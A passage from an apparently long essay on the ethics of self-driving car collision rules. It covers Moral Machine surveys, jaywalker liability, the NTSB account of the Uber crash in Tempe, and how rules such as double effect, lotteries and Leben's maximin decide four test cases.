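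Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. An equally accurate third option would have been for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment remained high for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but fell to 61.1 per cent for age. On lawbreaking, a small majority (53.1 per cent) now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

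Awad and colleagues also produced unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After the 13 crashes, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, with equal treatment in the middle. Each slider began at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices she had just made. More than 99 per cent of visitors to this page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers data from 585,531 people.

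The four strong preferences, for humans, greater numbers, the young and the law-abiding, all persisted, since the most common slider position for each was not the middle. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. Only the result for status was surprising, because visitors had tended to save people of higher status in the crashes but mostly asked for equal treatment when they saw the slider. Many of them seem to have been acting on a bias they didn't endorse.

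The sliders are much better evidence about status than about age. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair worry that someone who has just saved a series of children, and then finds the age slider already set towards the baby, may leave it roughly there to avoid contradicting herself. Awad and colleagues checked for this by looking only at people who had moved the slider in question, but that doesn't entirely remove the worry, because a person can adjust a slider a little without reconsidering where it started. The result for status is more convincing because visitors departed from their earlier choices despite the same pressure to be consistent.

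Bigman and Gray's third study is the most favourable to the loss-minimising rule. In it, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. Nearly 90 per cent chose the first car. However, anyone who wanted to protect children had to accept a car that also favoured the rich, so the result shows little about people's views on age alone.

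### What "equally" means

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* points out that "treat equally" could mean either that the car ignores personal characteristics or that it chooses at random. The ambiguity is worst in the question about numbers. A person who believes that every life counts equally might choose to save the larger group, as Parfit would, or might choose equal treatment because it sounds like the same belief.

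This may be why the answers about numbers changed so much between the first two studies. In the first, 60.0 per cent of people given a third option wanted to save the larger group and 39.7 per cent wanted equal treatment. The second study's figures are disputed. In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent wanted equal treatment. They treat the preference for the larger group as perhaps the most important finding in the book. Hölzer, reviewing the book, says that the supplementary tables appear to show the reverse, with 81.6 per cent for equal treatment, and that this would undermine a central part of the argument.

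Paulo and Kirchmair are almost certainly right. In their reply, Awad and colleagues compared the two supplementary tables and found that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A fall from 39.7 to 17.9 per cent, about 22 points, is within that range. On Hölzer's reading, support would have risen by about 42 points. Bigman and Gray would surely have mentioned such a rise, but they wrote that the only substantial change between the studies concerned lawbreaking. So most people in both studies wanted to save the greater number even when they could ask for equal treatment, and the majority was larger when the third option mentioned killing.

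Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to remove the ambiguity by distinguishing impartiality, which only excludes certain factors from a car's decision, from the further rule the car needs in order to act. If a car must kill either a man or a woman, impartiality rules out choosing by sex, but the car could still stay on course, choose at random, or alternate from one crash to the next.

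Their survey, which 102 people took in November 2023, offered each of these rules in turn as the third option. Participants chose it 76 per cent of the time when it was staying on course, 67 per cent when it was random choice and 61 per cent when it was alternation. This suggests that staying on course would be a popular way to break ties under the loss-minimising rule, although it won't always work. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. The loss-minimising rule excludes staying on course and leaves the two swerves tied, so the designer needs another tie-breaking rule, such as choosing between left and right at random.

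Participants again treated age differently from the other features, choosing the impartial option in only 41 per cent of the dilemmas about age, compared with 90 per cent of those about sex and 74 per cent of those about status. In the remaining age dilemmas, they preferred to save the child.

| Survey | Wording of the third option | Save the young | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | None | 96.1% | – |
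| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | Treat their lives equally | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Decide who dies without considering personal features | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 58.8% | 41.2% |

The more plainly the third option described what would happen to the child, the fewer people chose it. The last survey had only 102 respondents, but its margin of error is at most about ten points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain its difference from the second study. It also used different participants and questions, and Paulo and colleagues warn that the results are hard to compare. Still, the pattern suggests that many people like the idea of a car that ignores age until they picture what it would do.

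### What a survey can justify

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report that Harris, the philosopher who described the fair innings argument, calls the Moral Machine useless and naive. He compares it to settling whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. He says public morality develops slowly through history, art, literature and experience, whereas the website collects instant reactions from people playing a game and so does not distinguish moral judgements from prejudices.

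The visitors' treatment of status suggests that Harris is right about prejudice. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the experiment, has said that the team included status partly to show the limits of using such results for policy. But the comparison with the flat earth goes too far, because philosophers also use people's reactions to imaginary cases as evidence. Thomson supported her view of the footbridge by reporting what everyone she told about it had said. Nobody has a similar reason to treat people's wishes as evidence about the shape of the earth. Paulo and colleagues add that experts may not have much of an advantage, since research has found that the order and framing of cases influence professional philosophers' moral judgements too. If reactions to cases are evidence at all, so are the public's, though better surveys would give people time to think and hear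 the arguments.

Showing that people hold a view falls far short of justifying it. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population in which 70 per cent of people are elderly and a majority votes for cars to spare the elderly. Such a vote would be evidence of the voters' interests, but very little evidence of what is fair. The same would be true if a young population voted to spare the young.

The Moral Machine's creators claim less for it than Harris suggests. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues say that policy experts should settle these questions, rather than a referendum. In their view, officials need to know what the public thinks so that they can accommodate it or prepare to explain why they haven't, and they may use public opinion to choose between options when the experts disagree. A consequentialist has a further reason to care about public opinion, because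 outrage at a rule that ignored age could put people off self-driving cars, as a law that sacrificed passengers might.

Paulo and Kirchmair want to give public opinion a larger role than this. According to Hölzer, their book proposes a method that combines it with moral theory and human rights. They borrow much of the method from the ethicists Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane, who call it "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". It extends Rawls's idea that people should adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Policymakers start with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism, and with public preferences that researchers have "laundered" by removing the effects of bias and bad survey design. They then look for a policy that fits both.

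The method gives clear answers about status and numbers, but not about age. A preference for saving people of high status disappears as soon as people notice it, and no serious moral theory supports it for cars. A preference for saving the greater number holds up in every survey here, and many theories support it, at least when other things are equal. The preference for children is strong in some surveys and not in others, it varies with culture, and moral theories differ on it. Human rights might rule it out, but only for someone who already thinks favouring the young is wrongful discrimination rather than a fair way of sharing risk across a lifetime.

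Hölzer also wants policy to rest on studies that reflect what cars can actually do. A survey that tells people for certain that one victim is a child and the other is eighty assumes information the car may not have. Hölzer asks whether cars would need different software in different countries. A car that followed local opinion would protect a child more strongly in Mexico than in Japan, and the manufacturer would have to explain this to the parents of a child who died in Japan.

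## People who create the danger

In the crossing case, the loss-minimising rule requires the car to kill one bystander on the pavement to save three adults who stepped out against a red light. The bystander can complain that he did nothing wrong and that he dies because other people ignored a signal.

His complaint rests on the principle Kauppinen applies to riders, that the people responsible for a danger should bear the harm from it rather than others. Kauppinen defends this principle with two cases. In the first, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home from a student party when they jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. It is too late for her to brake, and she can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. In the second, misleading signs have sent three marathon runners off a closed course. They jump over a barrier in front of a car,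 which can miss them only by steering at one pedestrian.

The loss-minimising rule requires both vehicles to swerve, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Kauppinen agrees about the marathon runners, who could not have known the road was open, but thinks it would be wrong for Ricky to steer at Sven.

His principle can also require a swerve that kills people. If two people shove a third into the road after an insult, he would have the driver swerve into the two who shoved. The principle is therefore quite different from a rule against steering at people. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) argues that a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone if doing so puts others at risk. That rule would protect Sven regardless of why the three students were in the road.

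### Liability to harm

The principle draws on the philosophy of self-defence, in which liability is a central idea. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls a person liable to be killed when something he has done means that killing him would not wrong him. Liability is different from desert. If a murderer deserved to die, there would be a reason to kill him even when everyone could survive, but there is no such reason to kill someone who is merely liable.

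The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts liability with a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming someone who still has a right not to be harmed. The good achieved must be much greater than the harm, and many people think the victim can claim compensation. The bystander isn't liable, so a defender of the loss-minimising rule needs a lesser-evil justification for killing him.

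Killing people who are liable doesn't require a greater good. If three robbers are about to murder a woman for her wallet, she may kill all three to save herself. The numbers are the same as in the crossing case, but hardly anyone would tell her to die because three deaths are worse than one. In later work, McMahan applies the same reasoning to smaller harms, arguing that someone under attack should break the attacker's arm rather than defend herself in a way that does less harm but hurts an innocent bystander.

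Jaywalkers are not robbers, so a critic of the rule has to say how little a person can do and still become liable. Thomson thought it was enough that a person would otherwise violate someone's rights, even through no action of his own. On her view, you may kill a man who is about to crush you because a villain pushed him off a cliff. Kimberly Ferzan holds that only people who are to blame for a threat are liable. McMahan's view lies between these two. He holds that a person must be morally responsible for the threat but need not be to blame for it. On this view, the falling man isn't liable, because he didn't act. A careful driver is liable if his well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck, because he chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk of killing someone.

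Critics have mostly attacked the verdict on the careful driver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar objects that someone doesn't lose his right to life just because he made a slightly risky choice and then had terrible luck. The pedestrian could also have foreseen that a car might go out of control, so perhaps the two should toss a coin. Jonathan Quong argues that the overall benefits of careful driving justify the practice, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it, and the driver keeps his own rights. Murray (2014) finds McMahan's account too punitive towards people who bear very little responsibility. These are good objections, but they concern people who took proper care, which Tom, Dick and Harry did not. The three are responsible for the danger by McMahan's standard and to blame for it by Ferzan's.

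Applying this to crashes takes a further step, because the three students don't threaten Sven; only Ricky's truck does, and only if she turns it. Kauppinen therefore extends liability to anyone responsible for creating a situation in which somebody must suffer harm. In support, he imagines that Ricky does steer at Sven, who has a shield that can deflect the truck towards the students. Kauppinen thinks that Sven may use it, but that the students may not use one to deflect the truck towards him. He also thinks that the pedestrian in the marathon case may not deflect the car towards the lost runners. That verdict is doubtful, because many people would let the pedestrian defend himself against a car that someone has just aimed at him. If he may deflect it, Sven's permission to use the shield doesn't show that the students are liable.

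Kauppinen's other argument, which he takes from Scanlon, is better. A person has a weaker complaint about a dangerous policy if she had a real chance to avoid the danger. The three adults in the crossing case could have waited for the light to change. The bystander could have avoided the car only by staying off the pavement, which is far more to ask.

### From malice to innocence

On Kauppinen's account, a person is responsible for a dangerous situation if she was in a position to know that her action carried a real risk of creating it, could have done something else without unreasonable hardship, and acted voluntarily. The people who might be in a car's path vary greatly in how responsible they are for the danger.

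| Person in the road | State of mind | Responsibility for the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who steps out to make the car swerve | Intends the harm | Full |
| An adult who runs out for fun | Knows the risk and takes it | High |
| An adult who misreads the lights | Should have noticed the risk | Slight |
| An adult with dementia who wanders out | Cannot understand the risk | None |
| A young child chasing a ball | Cannot yet judge the risk | None, or very little |

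The adult who misreads the lights is the hardest case to classify. Kauppinen would hold her responsible because she was in a position to know better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Otsuka holds people responsible only if they are aware that what they are doing is dangerous, and she wasn't. The two accounts therefore disagree about what is probably a very common kind of jaywalker. Responsibility also depends on circumstances. A father who runs into the road to grab his child knows the risk as well as Tom, Dick and Harry did, but he isn't responsible for the danger because he has no acceptable alternative.

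Two people could exploit the loss-minimising rule to kill a lone passenger by stepping in front of her car on a cliff road. The car would drive over the edge to save them. The philosopher Roger Crisp considers a similar attack in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, where a car must either hit someone blocking the entrance to a tunnel or crash into the wall and kill its user. He would normally have the car spare an innocent child, but he thinks the case for driving on is much stronger if the person stepped out deliberately to make the car swerve. If cars can't distinguish the two cases, he suggests perhaps they should always drive on, and that we should warn parents even more firmly to keep children away from roads.

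Driving on would be a bad policy because it would sacrifice children to deter a crime that hardly anyone is likely to attempt. Children often run into roads by mistake, whereas an attacker would have to risk his own life on the car detecting him and swerving in time.

Cars can't make most of the distinctions in the table. Quartz points out that they cannot judge a pedestrian's intentions. Kauppinen thinks people are rather good at this. For example, drivers honk at a cyclist who assumes they will give way, but not at one who hasn't noticed them. He doubts that cars will soon pick up such subtle cues. A camera may be able to tell a small child from an adult, but a confused adult looks much like a careless one.

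### A minor offence

A rule that counts jaywalking against people can easily be too harsh. The usual penalty for crossing illegally is a small fine, and death would be far out of proportion to the offence. The distinction between liability and desert partly answers this worry, because the car isn't punishing anyone. It must still save everybody if it can, and the jaywalker is at a disadvantage only when the car has to hit either her or someone else.

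But McMahan also holds that liability comes in degrees, and that the less responsible a person is, the less others may do to her without wronging her. A moment's carelessness probably does not make someone liable to be killed. In the case of the careful driver, he answers that when a harm cannot be shared, it is fair for the more responsible person to suffer all of it, even if the difference in responsibility is slight. This is persuasive when the car must kill either one careless adult or one bystander, but much less so when three careless adults would die, since each of them has nearly as strong a claim to live as the bystander has.

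The law is a poor guide to responsibility because it varies from place to place. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, sets out the rules in Arizona. Between neighbouring junctions with traffic signals, pedestrians may cross only at a marked crosswalk, and anyone who crosses a road away from a crosswalk must give way to vehicles. In Britain, crossing an ordinary road against a red signal is generally no offence, and New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. A car that gave less weight to illegal crossers would give the same person less weight in Phoenix than in London for doing the same thing.

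Such a car would also misjudge individuals. A man who sprints across a London road without looking probably breaks no law, but he is responsible for the danger he creates. A woman in Phoenix who looks both ways and crosses an empty street between two sets of lights breaks the law, but she bears very little responsibility if a speeding car then comes round the corner. Arizona law still requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road, including jaywalkers.

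### Discounting a life

An engineer who still wanted responsibility to count could multiply each person's chance of dying by a weight, and have the car choose the action with the lowest total. The weight would be 1 for everyone except jaywalkers, who would have a lower weight, *w*. In the crossing case this gives:

*W*(stay) = *w* + *w* + *w* = 3*w*

*W*(swerve) = 1

The verdict reverses, and the car stays on course, if *w*, the weight given to each jaywalker's life, is less than 1/3. Halving the value of a jaywalker's life would not change the verdict, because the three would still count for 1.5, which is more than 1.

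Suppose the engineer gives each jaywalker a weight of 0.3. The car will now hit three jaywalkers rather than one bystander, but it will kill the bystander to save four jaywalkers, who together count for 1.2. This is hard to justify, because a fourth student jumping over the wall with Tom, Dick and Harry would not have made the first three any less reckless or Sven any less innocent.

To protect one bystander from being sacrificed for ten jaywalkers, the weight would have to be below 0.1, which gives bad results in other cases. Suppose a single jaywalker will certainly die if the car stays on course, while swerving into a barrier gives the passenger a 15 per cent chance of dying. With a weight of 0.09, staying scores 0.09 and swerving scores 0.15, so the car kills the jaywalker even though the passenger would probably survive the crash. In ordinary driving, if the software balances risk against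 delay, a lower weight would also make the car less likely to slow down for jaywalkers, even when nobody else was in danger.

Varying the weights by degree of responsibility would fit people's judgements better. If a reckless adult counted as 0.2 and a careless one as 0.9, the car would stay on course when the three were reckless (0.6) and swerve when they were careless (2.7). But it is hard to justify 0.2 rather than 0.4, which would reverse the first verdict, and the car can't distinguish reckless adults from careless ones.

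Kauppinen avoids weights by putting responsibility first, so that the car should minimise harm only when the principle about responsibility doesn't settle the matter. He allows other considerations, such as avoiding a catastrophe, to override responsibility, so an engineer applying his view would still need to know how many jaywalkers' deaths count as a catastrophe.

As with age, the car could instead consider illegal crossing only to break ties, sparing the bystander when it must kill either him or one jaywalker. This requires no figure for how much illegal crossing should count, and it adds no expected deaths. It would probably be popular, since visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people crossing legally. But it would still disadvantage some people who aren't responsible, unless the car could recognise them. It also leaves the verdict in the crossing case unchanged.

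### The motorcyclist's helmet

The loss-minimising rule ignores whether people behaved well, but it can still penalise them for being careful. In Goodall's example, the car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. The philosopher Patrick Lin, discussing the same choice, worried that riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a motorcyclist whom the car hits has a 0.6 chance of dying with a helmet and a 0.9 chance without one, and that the car chooses at random when both riders have helmets or neither does. One rider's chance of dying is then:

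| | Other rider wears a helmet | Other rider doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She wears a helmet | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| She doesn't | 0 | 0.45 |

Each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does. But if both go without, each has a 0.45 chance of dying, compared with 0.30 if both wear one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two cars that protect their own passengers.

A consequentialist can reply that incentives are consequences too and belong in the calculation. The formula for *D* leaves them out because it covers only the crash at hand. A rule consequentialist would compare whole policies, including the deaths of riders who gave up their helmets, and might decide that cars should ignore helmets. When only one of the two riders has a helmet, choosing at random gives 0.75 expected deaths rather than 0.6. The policy would still reduce deaths overall if it led enough riders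 to keep wearing helmets.

The reply shows that consequentialists needn't accept a self-defeating policy, but one who calculated the effect on helmet use would probably still target the rider with the helmet. The incentive to go without a helmet is probably tiny, because helmets also protect people in ordinary crashes, which are far more common. On the figures above, if other riders wear helmets, going without one makes sense only for someone who expects to be in more of these dilemmas than ordinary crashes. Most people would still find it just as unfair to hit the rider with the helmet, so their objection can't depend mainly on incentives.

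Kauppinen suggests that a rule consequentialist could defend his principle by appealing to incentives. If people accepted a moral code that ignored responsibility for accidents, they would have less reason to avoid creating danger, and more harm would result. This effect is probably small as well. Anyone who steps into traffic already risks her life and is unlikely to be thinking about crash software. Young children and confused adults could hardly respond to the incentive.

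The incentives for manufacturers may matter more. A company that could program its cars to count each jaywalker as a third of a person would have less reason to spend money on detecting jaywalkers.

### The crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was jaywalking when the Uber test car killed her in Tempe, but the car never faced a choice between her life and anyone else's. The failure was one of perception and design. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at about ten at night, and the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

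| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Out of the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still, out of the way | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | Nothing |
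| 1.5 | An unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path | Recognised an emergency, but held off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new object. It also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere only if it recognised them as a pedestrian and tracked them consistently, and it never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian.

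Uber's engineers deliberately delayed the car's emergency braking. They worried that false alarms would make it brake violently, so they had it wait for one second whenever it detected an emergency that called for hard braking. If the hardest braking they allowed still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the car would only slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The loss-minimising rule would have required the car to brake as hard as it could, because a slower impact gives the pedestrian a better chance of surviving.

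Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber knew to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact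 and didn't hit the pedestrian.

The NTSB also listed Herzberg's own behaviour as a contributing factor, because she crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. After 20 months, the investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. She may have been reckless, careless or too impaired to understand the danger, and a car with a few seconds to decide is unlikely to be able to tell which.

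Since cars can't make such judgements, Kauppinen suggests that human drivers might have to take control in places where collisions with people are likely. He accepts that this would probably mean more accidents. Judging by Waymo's figures, there would probably be many more. Human drivers would also seldom have time to work out why somebody was in the road. Asking the driver only to supervise the car wouldn't solve the problem either. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that the better the system works, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

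## Non-consequentialist rules tried on the same cases

Kauppinen's principle requires a car to know why people are in danger, which it usually can't know. Most other non-consequentialist rules need only facts about where people are, what would kill them and how likely they are to survive. An engineer could write each rule as a short instruction and try it on the barrier, pavement, age and crossing cases.

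### Leaving bystanders alone

The most direct way to protect a bystander is to forbid the car from steering at him. The car first works out who would be at risk if it braked in its lane. It then rejects any swerve that would make someone else more likely to die, and chooses the remaining action with the fewest expected deaths.

The rule's result in the barrier case depends on whether "someone else" includes passengers. The passenger in that case is safe as long as the car stays on course, so a rule that covered passengers would forbid the swerve, and the car would stay on course in all four test cases. A more plausible version, the bystander rule, covers only people outside the car, because a passenger is not a bystander to the car they are riding in. Under this rule, the car swerves in the barrier case and stays on course in the other three.

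Lawlor supports a rule of this kind by appealing to the importance of safe spaces such as pavements, which protect people only if vehicles stay off them. In one of his examples, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One sees a car coming, judges that she has time, and runs. Five others follow her, but the seventh thinks it looks unsafe and stays on the pavement. If the car mounted the pavement to save the five, it would kill the only person who had played safe.

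However, the rule is absolute. If a coach carrying fifty people can avoid going over a cliff only by hitting one pedestrian, the rule requires it to go over.

On a threshold view, the constraint no longer applies when enough lives are at stake. The car may steer at a bystander only if this saves more than *t* people for each bystander it kills. Frowe's figure of more than ten adults makes *t* equal to 10, so the car stays on course in both the pavement and crossing cases. If *t* is 4, the car swerves in the pavement case, where it saves five, but not in the crossing case, where it saves three. If *t* is 2, it swerves in both.

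This fits what many people think about both the single bystander and the coach, but any exact threshold has strange effects. Suppose *t* is 10 and a minibus with ten passengers is heading for the obstacle in the pavement case. It stays on course and all ten die. With an eleventh passenger on board, it would swerve and they would all live. Each of the ten has reason to wish that one more person were in danger with them. A defender can reply that every precise line has odd effects near it, as speed limits do, but a driver just over the speed limit gets a fine, whereas here ten people die for want of one more passenger. An engineer could avoid a sharp threshold by making the chance of a swerve rise gradually with the number of people at risk, though whether the car swerved would then depend partly on luck.

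### Side effects and means

The doctrine of double effect allows a person to cause harm that she foresees but doesn't intend, if the good she achieves is great enough. It forbids harming someone as a means to that good. In Foot's pair of cases, the judge needs the innocent man's death to calm the rioters, whereas the tram driver would be glad if the man on the other track escaped.

Software doesn't have intentions in the ordinary sense, but an engineer could approximate the doctrine by simulating each manoeuvre with the victim removed. The death is a side effect if the manoeuvre would still save the others, and the victim is the means if it wouldn't. In the footbridge case, nothing would stop the trolley without the large man, so he is the means. Swerving onto the pavement would save the five passengers even if the bystander weren't there, so the bystander's death is a side effect.

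The swerves in the barrier and crossing cases also pass this test. If "great enough" means only that fewer people die, the doctrine permits all three swerves. It forbids the swerve in the age case, which would kill two people to save one. A car that minimised deaths within these limits would act as the loss-minimising rule requires in all four cases, so the doctrine doesn't protect the bystander.

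Cases like the footbridge are hard to find on roads. Hölzer describes one that Paulo and Kirchmair invented. The brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches a red light, and it will kill five pedestrians unless someone redirects a small self-driving car into its path, which would kill the small car's only passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair treat this as the counterpart of the footbridge and think the sacrifice is wrong. But the small car would block the other one just as well without its passenger, so by the removal test her death is a side effect. The doctrine would forbid the sacrifice only if using an occupied car counted as using the person inside it.

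The doctrine of double effect explains why being used as a tool is especially insulting, but it is much less convincing as a complete account of when killing is wrong. Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who could not be moved. The sixth patient's death would be of no use to anyone, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that intention plays only a minor role in such cases.

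### Killing and letting die

Foot instead held that negative duties, which forbid harming people, are stricter than positive duties to help them. The judge must therefore let the hostages die rather than kill an innocent man. The tram driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he faces a conflict between negative duties and should do the lesser harm.

To program this, an engineer would label each possible death as a killing or a failure to save. The car would avoid killing if it could, and otherwise kill as few people as possible. Its verdicts would therefore depend on the labels. If the car is like Foot's driver, both options in each test case are killings, and the verdicts are the same as the loss-minimising rule's. If it is like Thomson's passer-by at the switch, swerving kills while staying on course only lets people die, so the car never swerves.

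Thomson originally thought that the passer-by may turn the trolley, but in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she argued that he may not. She imagined that he had a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. Morality doesn't require him to die for the five, she argued, but if he isn't willing to, he can't decently make the lone workman die for them instead. She thought the same holds when the third option isn't available. The workman isn't required to give up his life either, and the passer-by has no right to give it up for him.

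Hölzer takes this change of mind as a reason to stop treating redirection as an option for cars. But Thomson changed her mind only about the passer-by. She still accepted that the driver may turn the trolley, because if he doesn't, he kills five people. Her later view counts against swerving only if a self-driving car is more like the passer-by than the driver.

Her argument is also weaker when a community makes the rule for itself. Legislators who adopt the loss-minimising rule may one day be the bystander on the pavement, so they aren't imposing a risk they refuse to accept themselves. Someone who voted against the rule could still complain.

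Foot's ranking also seems to have an awkward implication. Suppose a surgeon has carelessly poisoned five patients, who will die unless he kills a sixth for organs. The ranking seems to imply that he should operate, since he will have killed five people if they die but only one if he operates. Foot's defenders can answer that only what the surgeon does now should count, not the earlier poisoning. But this answer threatens her verdict on the tram driver, who also set his tram moving before the danger appeared.

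### Drawing lots

Under a weighted lottery, the car in effect picks one person at random from everyone at risk and saves that person's group. In the pavement case, it swerves with probability 5/6.

If one option kills *m* people and the other kills *n*, the car kills the *m* with probability *n*/(*m* + *n*) and the *n* with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). The expected number of deaths is therefore 2*mn*/(*m* + *n*). This is always less than twice the number who would die if the car saved the larger group.

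Like Taurek's coin toss, the lottery gives people in the smaller group some chance of being saved. This is attractive when the two groups are nearly the same size, but much less so when they aren't. If a coach with fifty people on board has to hit either an obstacle or one pedestrian, all fifty will die in about one in every 51 such crashes under the lottery. Their families would learn that the coach could have saved them but hit the obstacle because of a random draw.

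The lottery doesn't resolve the dispute about the bystander either. In the pavement case it gives him a 1/6 chance of survival, which is too little if he has a right not to be killed, and arguably too much if he doesn't.

### Leben's maximin

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, compares three ways to score a possible collision. If a path carries a risk of 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for a cyclist, a utilitarian car adds these to get 90, and a selfish car counts only the 10. The car Leben proposes uses the highest individual risk, 80, and takes the path where this score is lowest, so that the worst-off person does as well as possible.

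Leben bases this rule on Rawls's veil of ignorance. People behind the veil value survival whatever else they want, so Leben applies maximin to their chances of surviving.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example. If the car slows down in its lane, it hits four pedestrians, who each have a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 0.01 chance. Anyone it doesn't hit has a 0.99 chance. Under maximin, the car takes the action with the higher minimum chance of survival, so it hits the pedestrians. This raises the minimum from 0.01 to 0.05, but it also raises the expected number of deaths from 1.03 to 3.81. If the pedestrians' and passenger's chances of surviving a crash were swapped, the car would swerve.

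Every chance of survival in the test cases is 0 or 1, so there are many ties. As Philosophical Disquisitions describes the algorithm, the car "masks" a tied value, moves on to the next-worst one, and chooses at random if only one value is left. Taken literally, this means the car deletes every 0, has only 1s left, and chooses at random.

In his book, Leben calls the procedure leximin, which normally means comparing the worst-off person under each action, then the second worst-off, and so on. In the barrier case, the chances of survival from lowest to highest are 0, 0, 0, 1 if the car stays on course and 0, 1, 1, 1 if it swerves. The lowest chances are equal, but the second-lowest is higher if the car swerves, so it swerves. When every death is certain, leximin always selects the action with the fewest deaths, as the loss-minimising rule does.

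The philosopher Geoff Keeling criticises Leben's proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Rawls's choosers distribute primary goods, which anyone would want whatever their plans. Keeling accepts that survival is such a good but doubts that a *probability* of survival is. If he is right, Leben's choosers are choosing between gambles rather than distributing primary goods.

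Keeling also argues against Leben from an axiom of standard decision theory. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to B when A carries a small enough risk of turning into C. Maximin can violate this. Suppose a thousand people each have a 2 per cent chance of survival if a car stays on course. If it swerves, 999 of them are safe and one has a 1 per cent chance of survival. Under maximin, the car stays on course and about 980 people die. Someone who might be any of the thousand would have to be extraordinarily cautious to want that.

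Leben has two replies to the charge that his rule is counterintuitive. People who didn't know who they would be might prefer maximin, and every rule gives surprising results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply is true, but some surprising results are much worse than others. Leben also predicts that maximin might lead to fewer fatal collisions than minimising the total risk. That is hard to believe where the risks are probabilities of death, because the lowest total is by definition the fewest expected deaths.

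### The verdicts together

The last column gives the number of deaths if each of the four cases happens once.

| Rule | Barrier | Pavement | Age | Crossing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-minimising rule | Swerve | Swerve | Stay | Swerve | 4 |
| Bystander rule | Swerve | Stay | Stay | Stay | 10 |
| Threshold of more than ten | Swerve | Stay | Stay | Stay | 10 |
| Double effect | Swerve | Swerve | Stay | Swerve | 4 |
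| Foot's ranking, car as driver | Swerve | Swerve | Stay | Swerve | 4 |
| Foot's ranking, car as passer-by | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | 12 |
| Weighted lottery | Swerve (3/4) | Swerve (5/6) | Stay (2/3) | Swerve (3/4) | 6 on average |
| Leben's leximin | Swerve | Swerve | Stay | Swerve | 4 |

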